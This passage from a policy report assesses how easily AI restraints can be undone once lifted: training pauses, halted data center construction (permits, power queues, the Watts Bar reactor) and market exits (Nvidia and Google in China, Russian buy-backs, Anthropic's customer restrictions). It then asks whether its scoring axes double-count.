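| Third-party dependence | Low if the developer chose the cap, high if a treaty imposed it | Low if chosen, high if imposed | Medium if chosen, high if imposed |
| Tacit capacity lost | Low, or medium if the cap is far below the old size of runs | Low (inferred) | Medium if staff stay and practise on existing models, high if the team breaks up |

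The holding cost of a cap is close to zero because chips and engineers keep doing useful work. The holding cost of a pause depends on demand. A developer with more customers than it can serve may make money by using the freed chips to serve them, while one without customers pays for idle machines as well as idle staff.

A long pause scores medium on third-party dependence, even if the developer chose to pause, because tenants or customers will be using the developer's chips and former employees will have other jobs.

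The scores for long pauses are the least certain because nobody has yet restarted frontier training after a year-long pause. OpenAI's engineers were away from their largest runs for only weeks, and they kept working on the same systems during that time.

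## How easily can halted data center construction be resumed?

A construction halt leaves a developer's existing chips running but delays the computing power the developer expected to add. The time to restore is therefore the extra work time the halt creates. If a site had 10 months of work left when building stopped and needs 13 once the halt ends, the time to restore is three months. It can range from almost nothing to years, depending largely on how far along the work was when it stopped.

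### What survives at each stage

Developers usually secure land and permits first, and then a contract for power. They then build the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof) and install the chips last. In practice these stages overlap.

| Stage when work stops | What survives | What may expire or go out of date | What the developer may have to buy again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | The land, surveys and plans | Building and environmental permits | New applications and some design work |
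| Power contract | The place in the queue, if the developer keeps paying | Deadlines for taking the power | Deposits and grid studies, if it gave up its place |
| Shell | Foundations, steel, roof and buried cables | Permits, warranties and the cooling design | A returning crew, and perhaps different cooling and wiring |
| Chips installed | Nearly everything | The value of the chips | Newer chips, after a long halt |

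A halted project can quickly lose its building permit. Under the International Building Code, a model code that most American states have adopted in some form, a permit becomes invalid if work stops for 180 days, though a local official can extend it. Extensions cost a government almost nothing, so a government that orders a halt could also suspend these deadlines.

Power contracts last longer, but holding one can be expensive. Since July 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has made new data centers above 25 megawatts pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether or not they use it. A developer with a contract for 200 megawatts could pay for 170 while its site stood empty. The developer can weigh that expense against losing its place.

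A data center shell designed for one generation of chips may need new pipes and wiring before it can hold the next. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power use of an ordinary server rack at about 10 kilowatts and that of a standard Nvidia AI rack at over 100. Fans and air conditioning can cool the ordinary rack, but the Nvidia rack needs liquid cooling.

Once the chips have arrived, the main loss is their falling value. Suppose Alder has $10 billion worth of chips in a building it may not finish. If they lose a quarter of their value in a year, Alder loses $2.5 billion. By comparison, when a judge halted Google's Project Skyway in Minnesota in June 2026, the general contractor estimated that delays could cost about $5 million or more (Obando 2026, *Judge halts Google data center project in Minnesota*). Alder could avoid most of its loss by moving the chips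 to a finished building with spare power, if it had one.

### How long building takes

Finke set a notice period using Epoch AI's estimated build times of four and 12 months. The table lists these with Epoch AI's other estimates.

| Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Existing building, fastest case | Cluster complete | 122 days |
| Finished roof, standard assumption | First operation | 150 days |
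| Start of construction, fastest plan | 1 gigawatt | 12 months |
| Start of construction, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | About 2 years |
| Start of construction, range across large sites | 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

The AI company xAI set up Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days, after being told that the job would take two years. But xAI used a former appliance factory, so it already had a shell. The 122 days are therefore a better guide to resuming construction halted at the shell stage than to building on an empty site. The figure is also close to the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, provided that cooling and power are ready.

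The range of 1 to 3.6 years comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Builders now seem to be near the faster end, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Based on these figures, restoring a halted project should take at most roughly two years, because a developer can abandon a half-built site that has become useless and build another in that time. This limit holds only if power is available for the new site.

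### Losing a place in the queue

Losing a place in the queue for a grid connection can delay a data center longer than the remaining construction does. Suppose a developer has 12 months of building left and the utility has promised to connect the site in 18 months, but the developer then stops work for 12 months. If it keeps its contract and the utility carries on, the connection is six months away when the halt ends, and the site opens when the building is finished. If it gave up its place and reapplies when the halt ends, and new applicants wait four years, the finished building will have no power for three years.

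| What happens to the grid connection | Power arrives after the halt ends | Site opens after the halt ends | Delay to the original opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its place and the utility carries on | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Alder keeps its place but the utility also stops | 18 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Alder gives up its place | 48 months | 48 months | 42 months |

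In the first case, a 12-month halt delays the opening by only six months, because Alder would have spent the other six waiting for power anyway. A government that wanted its halt to be easy to reverse could stop construction but let the grid work continue.

Power is already the scarcest input. According to Latitude Media, the largest technology companies named capacity as their limiting factor in every quarterly earnings call in 2025. Developers can try to avoid the grid by buying gas turbines, but Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* describes a backlog of several years for commercial turbines, which one supplier gets around by converting the cores of old Boeing 747 engines.

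Chips can pile up unused if deliveries continue while construction is halted. Ambition Capital quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warning of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". A developer that cancels its orders avoids this but goes to the back of the queue. One with several sites can send the chips elsewhere, so the choice between keeping and cancelling orders is hardest for a company that has stopped building everywhere.

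### Sites that stopped and started again

Microsoft has paused and resumed work in two American states since the start of 2025, both times for commercial reasons. In January 2024 it broke ground on the first phase of a $3.3 billion campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. A year later it paused early work on the second phase. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* reports that the company wanted to consider how recent changes in technology might affect the design, and expected this to take months. It also planned to discuss any effect on its permits with the authorities.

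Later in 2025 Microsoft stopped construction at two expansion sites where it had already done preliminary work, according to CBS 58's *Microsoft halts construction on portions of the $3.3B Mount Pleasant campus*. A source familiar with the project called such pauses "not abnormal". That September Microsoft committed another $4 billion to the Mount Pleasant campus over three years, as Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre* reports. By June 2026 crews were laying foundations and erecting steel for the second building, which Microsoft (2026) expects to complete in 2028.

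Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that time the pause added. The first phase is a poor baseline because it ran late even though work on it never stopped. In January 2025 a spokesperson expected it to operate that year, but Microsoft brought its equipment online in April 2026. Large sites slip by a few months without any halt, so a short delay after a restart is weak evidence that the halt caused it.

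Microsoft's Ohio sites were at an earlier stage. In October 2024 Microsoft announced a $1 billion plan for three campuses in Licking County, and in April 2025 it put all three on hold. It had already hired a general contractor, Ames Construction, for the first campus, in New Albany, according to ENR's *Microsoft Hits Pause Button on $1B in Data Centers in Ohio*. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Microsoft Pulls Away from Data Center Plans in Ohio* (2025) reports that Microsoft kept the land, planned to make two of the three sites available for farming, and would still pay for the road and utility upgrades it had promised.

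Ames kept working at New Albany during the pause. Microsoft's *New Albany datacenter construction update* describes site preparation continuing through the winter, including work to stabilise the ground and a plan to sow seed once grading was finished. Bare soil erodes, so a developer that leaves a site partway through earthworks may have to redo some of that work.

At Hebron, another of the three sites, Microsoft resumed after about ten months. The trade database Baxtel records that site preparation began in early 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. Work on the substation is under way, and the buildings will follow. Microsoft also hired Ames for Hebron, so it had a contractor it had used before. Its return was easier because it still owned its land in Licking County, where Google and Meta had also invested (O'Brien 2025).

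If a company stops building on a site it does not own, another company can take the site. The computing power then still gets built, and the first company cannot have the site back until the new tenant leaves. OpenAI, for example, did not own the site at Abilene where it and the cloud company Oracle dropped a planned expansion in March 2026, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that Meta was by then considering leasing the site from its developer, Crusoe. According to Tom's Hardware, the chipmaker Nvidia wanted its own hardware there instead of a competitor's, so it gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it attract Meta.

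OpenAI infrastructure executive Sachin Katti said the company chose to put the extra capacity in other locations, according to Industrial Info. Losing one site matters much less to a developer with many sites than a halt that covers them all.

Two other pauses were caused by problems outside construction. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate project in Britain, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, reports that Crusoe paused a site in Wyoming after failing to win customers for it, including Google. If a government lifts a construction halt, some sites may stay empty because their tenants have gone.

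### When a whole region stops

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used. In January 2022 the government announced it would allow them again, but it rationed the new capacity. In July 2023 it chose the first four proposals, which totaled about 80 megawatts, or roughly 6% of the 1.4 gigawatts the country already had. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more.

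Much of the construction had meanwhile moved across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had almost no data centers in 2021, but by 2024 it had more than a gigawatt of capacity in operation, under construction or planned. Singapore could lift its moratorium at any time, but it could not bring those projects back. The developers lost much less than Singapore did, since most wanted computing power in the region and could get it a short drive away.

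In 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped offering connections to new data centers around Dublin, and it expected to keep refusing them until 2028. In December 2025, the energy regulator began requiring new data centers across the country to provide generators or batteries that can match their demand, and in time to cover 80% of their yearly use with additional Irish renewable power. A developer that stopped in 2021 and wants to resume therefore has to pay for generators or batteries as well as the data center.

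The effect of the Dublin restriction also depended on whether a developer had already signed a grid contract. Developers with contracts kept building and filling their sites, and data centers' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. The rest had to wait, generate their own power or go elsewhere.

Amsterdam's one-year halt, which began in July 2019, ended with limits on where companies could build and how much power they could use. None of the three places went back to its old rules. During each halt, officials wrote new conditions that developers had to meet once it was lifted.

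American states have less experience of ending such stops. New York's moratorium dates only from July 2026. Texas had a pause in force by early August, and BloombergNEF analysts warned that the risk to the state's boom would grow the longer the pause lasted (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Developers are meanwhile turning to more flexible plans and to technologies they once considered too unwieldy (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). In late October the largest cloud companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites despite state restrictions (Bousquin, 2026, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*).

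### A reactor that waited 22 years

No AI data center has stood half-built for many years, so evidence about long halts must come from other kinds of construction. One of the longest halts was at Watts Bar 2, a nuclear reactor in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, began building it in 1973, stopped in 1985 and resumed in 2007.

Official accounts give different reasons for the stop. EIA's *First new U.S. nuclear reactor in almost two decades* (2016), from the government's energy statistics agency, says that the nuclear regulator had found weaknesses in TVA's nuclear programme. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Project Set-Up and Management Issues* (2012) cites slower growth in power demand and rising construction costs. When work stopped, the main structures were standing and workers had installed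 equipment including the reactor's coolant pipes.

TVA kept the Watts Bar Unit 2 site and its construction permit, which the regulator extended in 2000, 2008 and 2013, the last time to September 2016, according to NRC's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Reactivation*. But POWER magazine reports that TVA moved some of the equipment to other projects. When TVA decided to finish the reactor, a study found it about 60% complete, with $1.7 billion already spent.

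| | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Further cost | $2.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Construction complete | October 2012 | 2015 |
| First power to the grid | 2013 | June 2016 |

Commercial operation began in October 2016. Finishing the reactor cost 88% more than expected in the 2007 plan. TVA's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Timeline* says the project finished "on budget", but this is true only of a budget that TVA had raised during the project.

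The inspector general blamed the overrun mainly on poor preparation and weak management. A 2005 estimate had only adjusted one from 1994 for inflation. In 2007 the site's manager ended the next planning study before engineers had finished walking through the plant to record what was there. TVA then set aside only about 6% for unexpected costs. Construction started before enough of the design was ready, so workers ran short of instructions.

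The halt made some of these mistakes more expensive, though bad management can also ruin a project that has never stopped. Unlike engineers on a new site, who know what they have installed, those at Watts Bar had to find out which old parts were still usable. The contractor's delay in obtaining a nuclear certificate made it harder to decide whether to repair old valves or replace them. The inspector general also told TVA to set up a programme for passing on the knowledge of its ageing nuclear workforce.

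Rule changes also added to the cost. World Nuclear News' *Watts Bar 2 final completion cost approved* attributes $125 million of extra work, about 6% of the $2.2 billion overrun, largely to cybersecurity rules and to the safety requirements that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident.

The pace before 1985 is a better guide to the cost of the halt than the overrun, which measures how wrong the plan was. TVA had built 60% of the reactor in 12 years, and at that rate the remaining 40% would have taken eight years. Construction after the restart also took about eight. The first 60% cost $1.7 billion, or about $4.8 billion in 2012 prices, so the rest would have cost about $3.2 billion at the old rate. TVA spent $4.7 billion. By this rough estimate, the halt added around $1.5 billion and very little construction time, though percentages of completion are a crude measure and the work before 1985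 had itself been slow.

The plant's other reactor, Unit 1, had a much shorter halt. According to the *Watts Bar 2 White Paper*, TVA also stopped building it in 1985, but resumed in 1990 and began commercial operation in 1996. Unit 1 thus took six years to reach operation after a five-year halt, compared with nine years for Unit 2 after a 22-year halt. Unit 1 had been much closer to completion, so the three-year difference may have little to do with the length of the halt.

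### Why a data center should be easier

Construction of a reactor is harder to resume than construction of a data center, mainly because of nuclear safety rules. TVA needed an operating licence as well as a construction permit, and its operators went through 18 months of training and testing before the regulator licensed them. The builder needed special certification for its work on pressure equipment. A data center needs permits for its building, power and backup generators, but no comparable licensing or certification before its chips can be switched on.

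TVA was also restarting work that had almost stopped in the United States, where no new reactor had come into service since Unit 1. Data center builders have had plenty of recent practice, and nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to the first Mount Pleasant building alone. A developer whose old site proves unusable can also build a new data center elsewhere in about two years, while TVA had no alternative that quick.

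The reactor makes a long halt look easier to recover from than it would be for a data center, which has to compete with newer ones. A finished reactor of 1,150 megawatts was as useful in 2016 as it would have been in 1990. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued through a two-year halt, a site designed to match the record before the halt would have about a fifth of the record capacity after it.

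### Scores for construction halts

The scores below are for one developer that stops building for about a year while others continue. The target is to finish the site, once work resumes, in the construction time that remained when work stopped.

| Axis | Early stage: land and permits, no firm power contract | Late stage: shell built, power contract kept |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | Weeks or months; years if it loses its turn for power | Weeks or months; longer if it needs new cooling |
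| Cost to restore | Low | Moderate, or high if newer chips require a redesign (inferred) |
| Third-party dependence | Medium if permits survive, high if they lapse | Medium |
| Tacit capacity lost | Low | Low (inferred) |

The early-stage scores for time and cost are based mainly on Microsoft's ten-month pause in Ohio, where there was little to rebuild. Holding the site probably cost little, since Microsoft owned the land and could let farmers use it. Holding costs are higher at a late stage, because the developer has to protect the building and pay for power it does not use.

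A developer depends most on outsiders if the project is halted early, when it may need both a new permit and a grid connection to resume. Many American cities and counties have moved to pause data centers, so a local council that approved a site before the halt may not approve it again. If the building's shell is already up, the developer still relies on its utility and contractor, but neither has much reason to refuse.

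Contractors hold most of the know-how for building data centers, and when one developer stops, they stay in practice by moving to other sites. During a national halt of several years, electricians and steelworkers could still find work on factories and hospitals, but specialists in liquid cooling and very large power systems would have less to do, and their suppliers might close production lines. The loss of skill would probably be medium, and restoring construction would probably take years, because every developer would return to the same crews, turbine makers and grid operators at once.

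## How easily can a company return to a market it left?

A company that leaves a market usually keeps the models, chips and engineers it would need to serve that market again. Customers and licences are harder to regain because they depend on other people's decisions. For example, the US government twice allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell a restricted chip in China, and both times China's government kept most of the chips out.

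### Four ways to leave

Companies can leave a market in four main ways, listed here in order of how much they usually have to rebuild.

| Form of exit | What the company still has there | What it needs in order to return |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a class of customers | Its product, licences and other customers | New terms of service, and customers who still want the product |
| Withdrawing a product | Staff, licences and other products | A relaunch, perhaps with new approvals |
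| Closing local operations | Its brand, and sometimes its registrations | New offices, staff, suppliers and licences |
| Selling its assets | Possibly a right to buy them back | The new owner's cooperation, or a business built from nothing |

Each form usually includes the ones above it. A carmaker that sells its factory has also closed its local operations and withdrawn its cars, so it has to undo all of that to return. An AI developer can often limit itself to the first form. One that worries about surveillance might refuse to sell to police forces in a country while still selling to hospitals there.

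The order reflects only the work the company itself must do. Nvidia withdrew its data center chips from China but still sells gaming and workstation chips there. It cannot bring the data center chips back by rebuilding anything.

### Why customers may not come back

Suppose a customer has built its software around a model from Alder, the invented developer. When Alder leaves the country, the customer spends $300,000 on moving to Birch, Alder's rival. Alder later returns with a model that is worth $100,000 a year more to this customer than Birch's. Moving back would cost another $300,000 and take three years to pay off. If the customer plans only two years ahead, it stays with Birch, even though it would have stayed with Alder if Alder had never left.

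Dixit's restart threshold applies here too, except that the customer pays to restart. Alder could offer to cover the expense, but doing so for 1,000 such customers would add $300 million to its cost to restore.

Customers can often switch AI services easily. Many developers' models accept requests in similar formats, so a programmer may only need to redirect the requests and test the results. This lets customers leave quickly and return just as quickly. Chips are much harder to switch, because engineers may have to rewrite software made for one company's chips before it runs well on another's. A short absence, such as the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5, gives customers less reason to rebuild their products around a rival.

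Meanwhile the rival earns the income the departed company gave up, and can spend it on a better product. Licences may lapse, and the host government may come to prefer a local supplier because no foreign government can order that supplier to leave.

### Nvidia in China

American export controls, which Nvidia lobbied against, forced the company out of the Chinese market for data center chips. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when a government restrains its own industry and then reverses the policy.

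According to Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026, the US government began requiring licences for the A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, and in October 2023 it also restricted the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia then sold an even weaker chip, the H20.

Nvidia's Chinese sales grew despite these early controls. The table's figures come from *Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's annual accounts. They cover sales of all products, including gaming chips, to customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong.

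| Year to late January | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

As long as Nvidia had a weaker chip to offer, its customers could stay with its products and software. That ended in April 2025, when the US government required a licence for the H20 as well.

| Date | American decision | China's response | Result for Nvidia |
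|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | None needed | $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments |
| August 2025 | Begins licensing some H20 sales | Restricts purchases | About $60 million in sales |
| February 2026 | Begins licensing small amounts of the stronger H200 | Restricts imports | $0.4 billion charge; under $0.9 billion in sales in the quarter to July |
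| August to October 2026 | Licences continue | Still withholds approval for large-scale imports | $2.4 billion in sales |
| November 2026 | Issues new export rules | No change reported | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 |

The $60 million figure comes from Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the year to January 2026. In the later filing, the company wrote that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory. That is nearly accurate, since $60 million is little more than 1% of the $4.5 billion charge.

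The H200 did better for a while. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But even in the best quarter, sales were $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue. The terms were also worse than before the controls. Each chip had to go through the United States for inspection, which triggered a 25% tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers.

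### China's reasons for refusing

China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and the controls gave it new reasons to distrust Nvidia. After American legislators proposed mandatory security features in exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but says the suspicion discouraged buyers. Proposals for locks on AI chips could make it similarly hard for any chipmaker to win back foreign customers.

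Obeying the controls also got Nvidia into legal trouble in China. In September 2025 the country's antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker products, as American law required. They said this broke the conditions they had set for approving Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

Chinese companies still want the chips. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes demand for AI chips that exceeds supply and several smuggling cases. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Customers could have had them within weeks if Beijing had approved the imports. The Chinese government was therefore the main obstacle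 to Nvidia's return in 2026, and customers switching to other suppliers was a smaller one.

### How much of the market Nvidia lost

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips vary a good deal.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95% | Not given | Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive |
| 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Bernstein, a brokerage |
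| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC, a market research firm |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | About 8% | About 50% | Bernstein |

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC figures showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, down 44%, which implies about 1.2 million a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, an increase about half as large as Nvidia's decline. Smaller Chinese firms also grew.

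IDC's 34% market share for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that it was "effectively foreclosed" from this market. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to July came to less than $890 million. If half of the 678,000 chips IDC counted were among those sales, they would have sold for less than about $2,600 each on average, whereas an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the chips must therefore have been other products or have reached China by other routes. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. The 34% is better evidence of how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies obtain than of how much Nvidia can openly sell to them.

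Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips had taken more than half of their home market by July, while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. Nvidia may lose some of that lead too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and such work makes it easier for other companies to switch.

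Export controls probably caused only part of the loss. The United States had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2019, and Chinese chipmakers were working towards self-sufficiency before the 2022 controls. Without those controls, Nvidia would still have faced growing local competition, but it would have had far more customers tied to its software.

### A company in good health with nowhere to sell

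Nvidia's ability to design and supply chips did not suffer. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. With so many other buyers, it has no need to keep idle staff or machines for China. It could serve the Chinese market again with little delay if it had a product that both governments would accept, but it said in its July filing that it could not make a competitive one under the current rules.

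Nvidia has not published an estimate of what returning to the market would cost. The cost would include adapting a product to both governments' demands and winning back software developers. It would not include the charges of $4.5 billion and $0.4 billion, which are losses from being shut out.

It isn't clear why shipments stopped in November. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that new American export rules had come out the previous day and that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and trade. If the decision was Nvidia's own, the halt was a voluntary exit from a market it had barely re-entered.

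### Google's search engine

Google's departure from China was closer to a free choice. It had run a censored search engine there since 2006. In January 2010, after a hacking attack that it traced to China, it announced that it would no longer censor results, and in March it began sending users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. It withdrew a product but kept engineers and advertising staff in the country.

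At the end of 2009 Google had roughly a third of the Chinese search market by revenue, and its local rival Baidu had most of the rest. A year later Google's share had fallen to about a fifth. China renewed Google's licence in the summer of 2010, after the company replaced the automatic redirection with a link that users had to click. But by mid-2014 the government had blocked nearly all of Google's services.

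In 2017 Google began developing Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. The Intercept, a news site, revealed the project in August 2018. That October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said internal tests showed the company could answer well over 99% of queries. Google therefore had the technology, but it lacked the Chinese government's approval, and more than a thousand of its employees signed a letter of protest. An executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

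Google had come to need its employees' consent as well. A developer that leaves a market on principle may recruit and keep people who share that principle, and they may object when it tries to go back. Nvidia didn't have this difficulty because it had never presented its exit as a matter of conscience.

### Buying back what one has sold

Some companies that left Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine tried to preserve their ability to return by including buy-back options in their sale contracts. Such an option gives the seller the right, but not the obligation, to repurchase the business within a set period.

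| | Renault | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|
| What it sold | Its majority stake in AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada cars, and a Moscow factory | Its Russian restaurant business, about 850 sites |
| Buyer | A state research institute for the stake, the city of Moscow for the factory | Alexander Govor, a local licensee |
| What the option covers | The AvtoVAZ stake | The restaurants |
| Length of the option | Six years, to 2028 | 15 years, to 2037 |
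| Loss recorded on leaving | About €2.2 billion | About $1.2 billion |

Neither company is known to have used its option. The war and the resulting sanctions removed most of the reason to return, so the lack of a buy-back is weak evidence that the options do not work. Other developments are more worrying for the sellers. In early 2025 the head of AvtoVAZ said that Renault would have to take account of about 112 billion roubles (then over $1 billion) invested since it left. Renault had reportedly sold its stake for one rouble. A few months later the lower house of the Russian parliament gave initial approval to a bill that would let current owners refuse some buy-backs by companies from countries Russia considers unfriendly.

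An option to buy back a business can also expire before conditions improve. In 2022, Mazda sold its share of a factory in Vladivostok for one euro, with a three-year option to buy it back. The option expired in October 2025.

Even if a company buys back its business, its customers may have switched to competitors. Chinese brands sold about half of the new cars in Russia within two years of the Western carmakers' departure. McDonald's might find it easier to return, because Govor, the buyer, agreed to keep its employees for at least two years and reopened the restaurants under a new name. Many cooks and managers therefore kept using their skills while Govor paid their wages. An AI developer leaving a country could do something similar by leasing its data center to a local operator, with a right to take it back and a requirement to retain the technicians. It would not want to sell its model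 weights with a right to take them back, since the buyer could keep a copy.

### A developer that turned customers away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries where it does not sell, such as China. It had never offered its models in mainland China, but Chinese companies could use them through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said such companies might have to share data with their governments or use its models to help rival developers and military projects. This is the only exit described here in which an AI developer chose to supply less AI because of how others might use it.

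In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had forgone "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year in August 2025, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of it and $500 million about 10%. Anthropic has not published an estimate of what it would cost to restore service to these firms. That cost would probably be small, because the company's models, staff and servers are still serving other customers.

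Zhipu, a Chinese developer, almost immediately offered the customers Anthropic had refused free usage and help with moving to its own models. Some Chinese firms still wanted Anthropic's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers as training data. Because these firms were allegedly trying to copy the product, they are a poor guide to how many ordinary buyers would return.

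Anthropic could change its terms in a day. It has not done so, and nobody can tell from this case how long it would take to win the business back.

### Scores for market exit

This section counts a return as complete when the company regains its old level of sales to the customers it left. In a light exit, the company refuses some customers or withdraws one product for up to a year, but continues its other business in the country. In a full exit, it closes or sells everything there and stays out for several years.

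| Axis | Light exit | Full exit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | Days to reopen the service, perhaps months to regain customers (inferred) | Years, and possibly never |
| Cost to restore | Low (inferred) | High if the company must buy back or rebuild its business |
| Third-party dependence | Medium, or high if the host government objects | High |
| Tacit capacity lost | Low | Medium for knowledge of the local market, low for building and running models (inferred) |

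After a light exit, a company pays almost nothing to keep the option of returning, since its staff and machines can serve other buyers. After a full exit, it may pay to keep registrations and a small office. If it sells the business with a buy-back option, the new owner pays the running costs, but the seller will probably have accepted a lower price.

Nvidia and Google both withdrew products from China without closing their local operations. These partial exits were about as hard to undo as a full one, because they lasted for years and China's government objected to the return. A developer planning to leave a market should therefore think at least as much about the host government as about its own offices and equipment.

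These cases probably make return look harder than it would be for most AI developers that left a market out of caution. Companies left China and Russia during serious disputes between governments, and China had domestic firms ready to take over. ChatGPT returned to Italy, a friendly country with no comparable local product, after four weeks. Failed returns are also easier to find than successful ones because they attract more attention. Nvidia's experience is a fair guide for an American developer thinking of leaving China, but a poor one for a developer thinking of leaving Brazil or Canada, whose governments would have less reason to keep it out.

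## Can the four measures be ranked by reversibility?

The four measures can be only partly ranked by reversibility. If they last equally long, a release pause is generally easier to undo than a training pause or a construction halt. Training pauses, construction halts and market exits have no fixed order, because how reversible each one is depends heavily on how the developer carries it out.

The table combines the scores for the four measures in the case where one developer chose the measure while others carried on. Grade A means an AI developer has stopped and restarted, so there is at least a rough figure for the time to restore. Grade B means the evidence comes from an incomplete AI case or from another industry. Grade C means the scores are inferences.

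| Measure and duration | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third-party dependence | Tacit capacity lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause, weeks | About a day | Low | Low | Low | A |
| Release pause, years | Days to months | Low to moderate | Medium | Low to medium | C |
| Training cap, years | Days to weeks | Low | Low | Low to medium | C |
| Training pause, weeks | At most 11 days | Low | Low | Low | A |
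| Training pause, years | Months or longer | Moderate to high | Medium | Medium to high | C |
| Construction halt at an early stage, about a year | Weeks to years | Low | Medium to high | Low | B |
| Construction halt at a late stage, about a year | Weeks to months, or longer | Moderate to high | Medium | Low | B |
| Light market exit, up to a year | Days to months | Low | Medium to high | Low | B |
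| Full market exit, years | Years, possibly never | High | High | Low to medium | B |

Even in the grade A rows, the scores for cost and tacit capacity are inferences. If a government imposes the measure, third-party dependence becomes high in every row, so it no longer distinguishes the measures.

### Do the axes count the same thing twice?

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, must wait six months for a permit. The wait lengthens its time to restore, and needing the permit raises its third-party dependence. Lost skill also overlaps with time and cost, since a team out of practice takes longer and wastes more computing power. A critic could therefore say that time and cost already cover everything, and that the other two measures double-count it.

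This problem also arises in composite indicators, which combine several measurements into one score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that if two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the combined weight of both. But a close correlation does not prove that two indicators measure the same thing. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could describe different aspects of adopting technology.

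*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, offers a test for whether two criteria can both be counted. Suppose a drug company is choosing between two compounds that would cost the same to develop and earn the same return, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, medical need matters to it for some reason besides money, and it can legitimately count both.

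The same test works for restraints. Suppose Alder can choose between restraints that would each take an average of six months and cost $60 million to undo, though the reasons for the time and cost differ.

| Reason for the six months | Who controls the delay | How uncertain it is | Whether money helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder must repair its own cluster | Alder | Five to seven months | Yes, up to a point |
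| A regulator must grant a permit | The regulator | Equally likely to be one month or 11 | Rarely |
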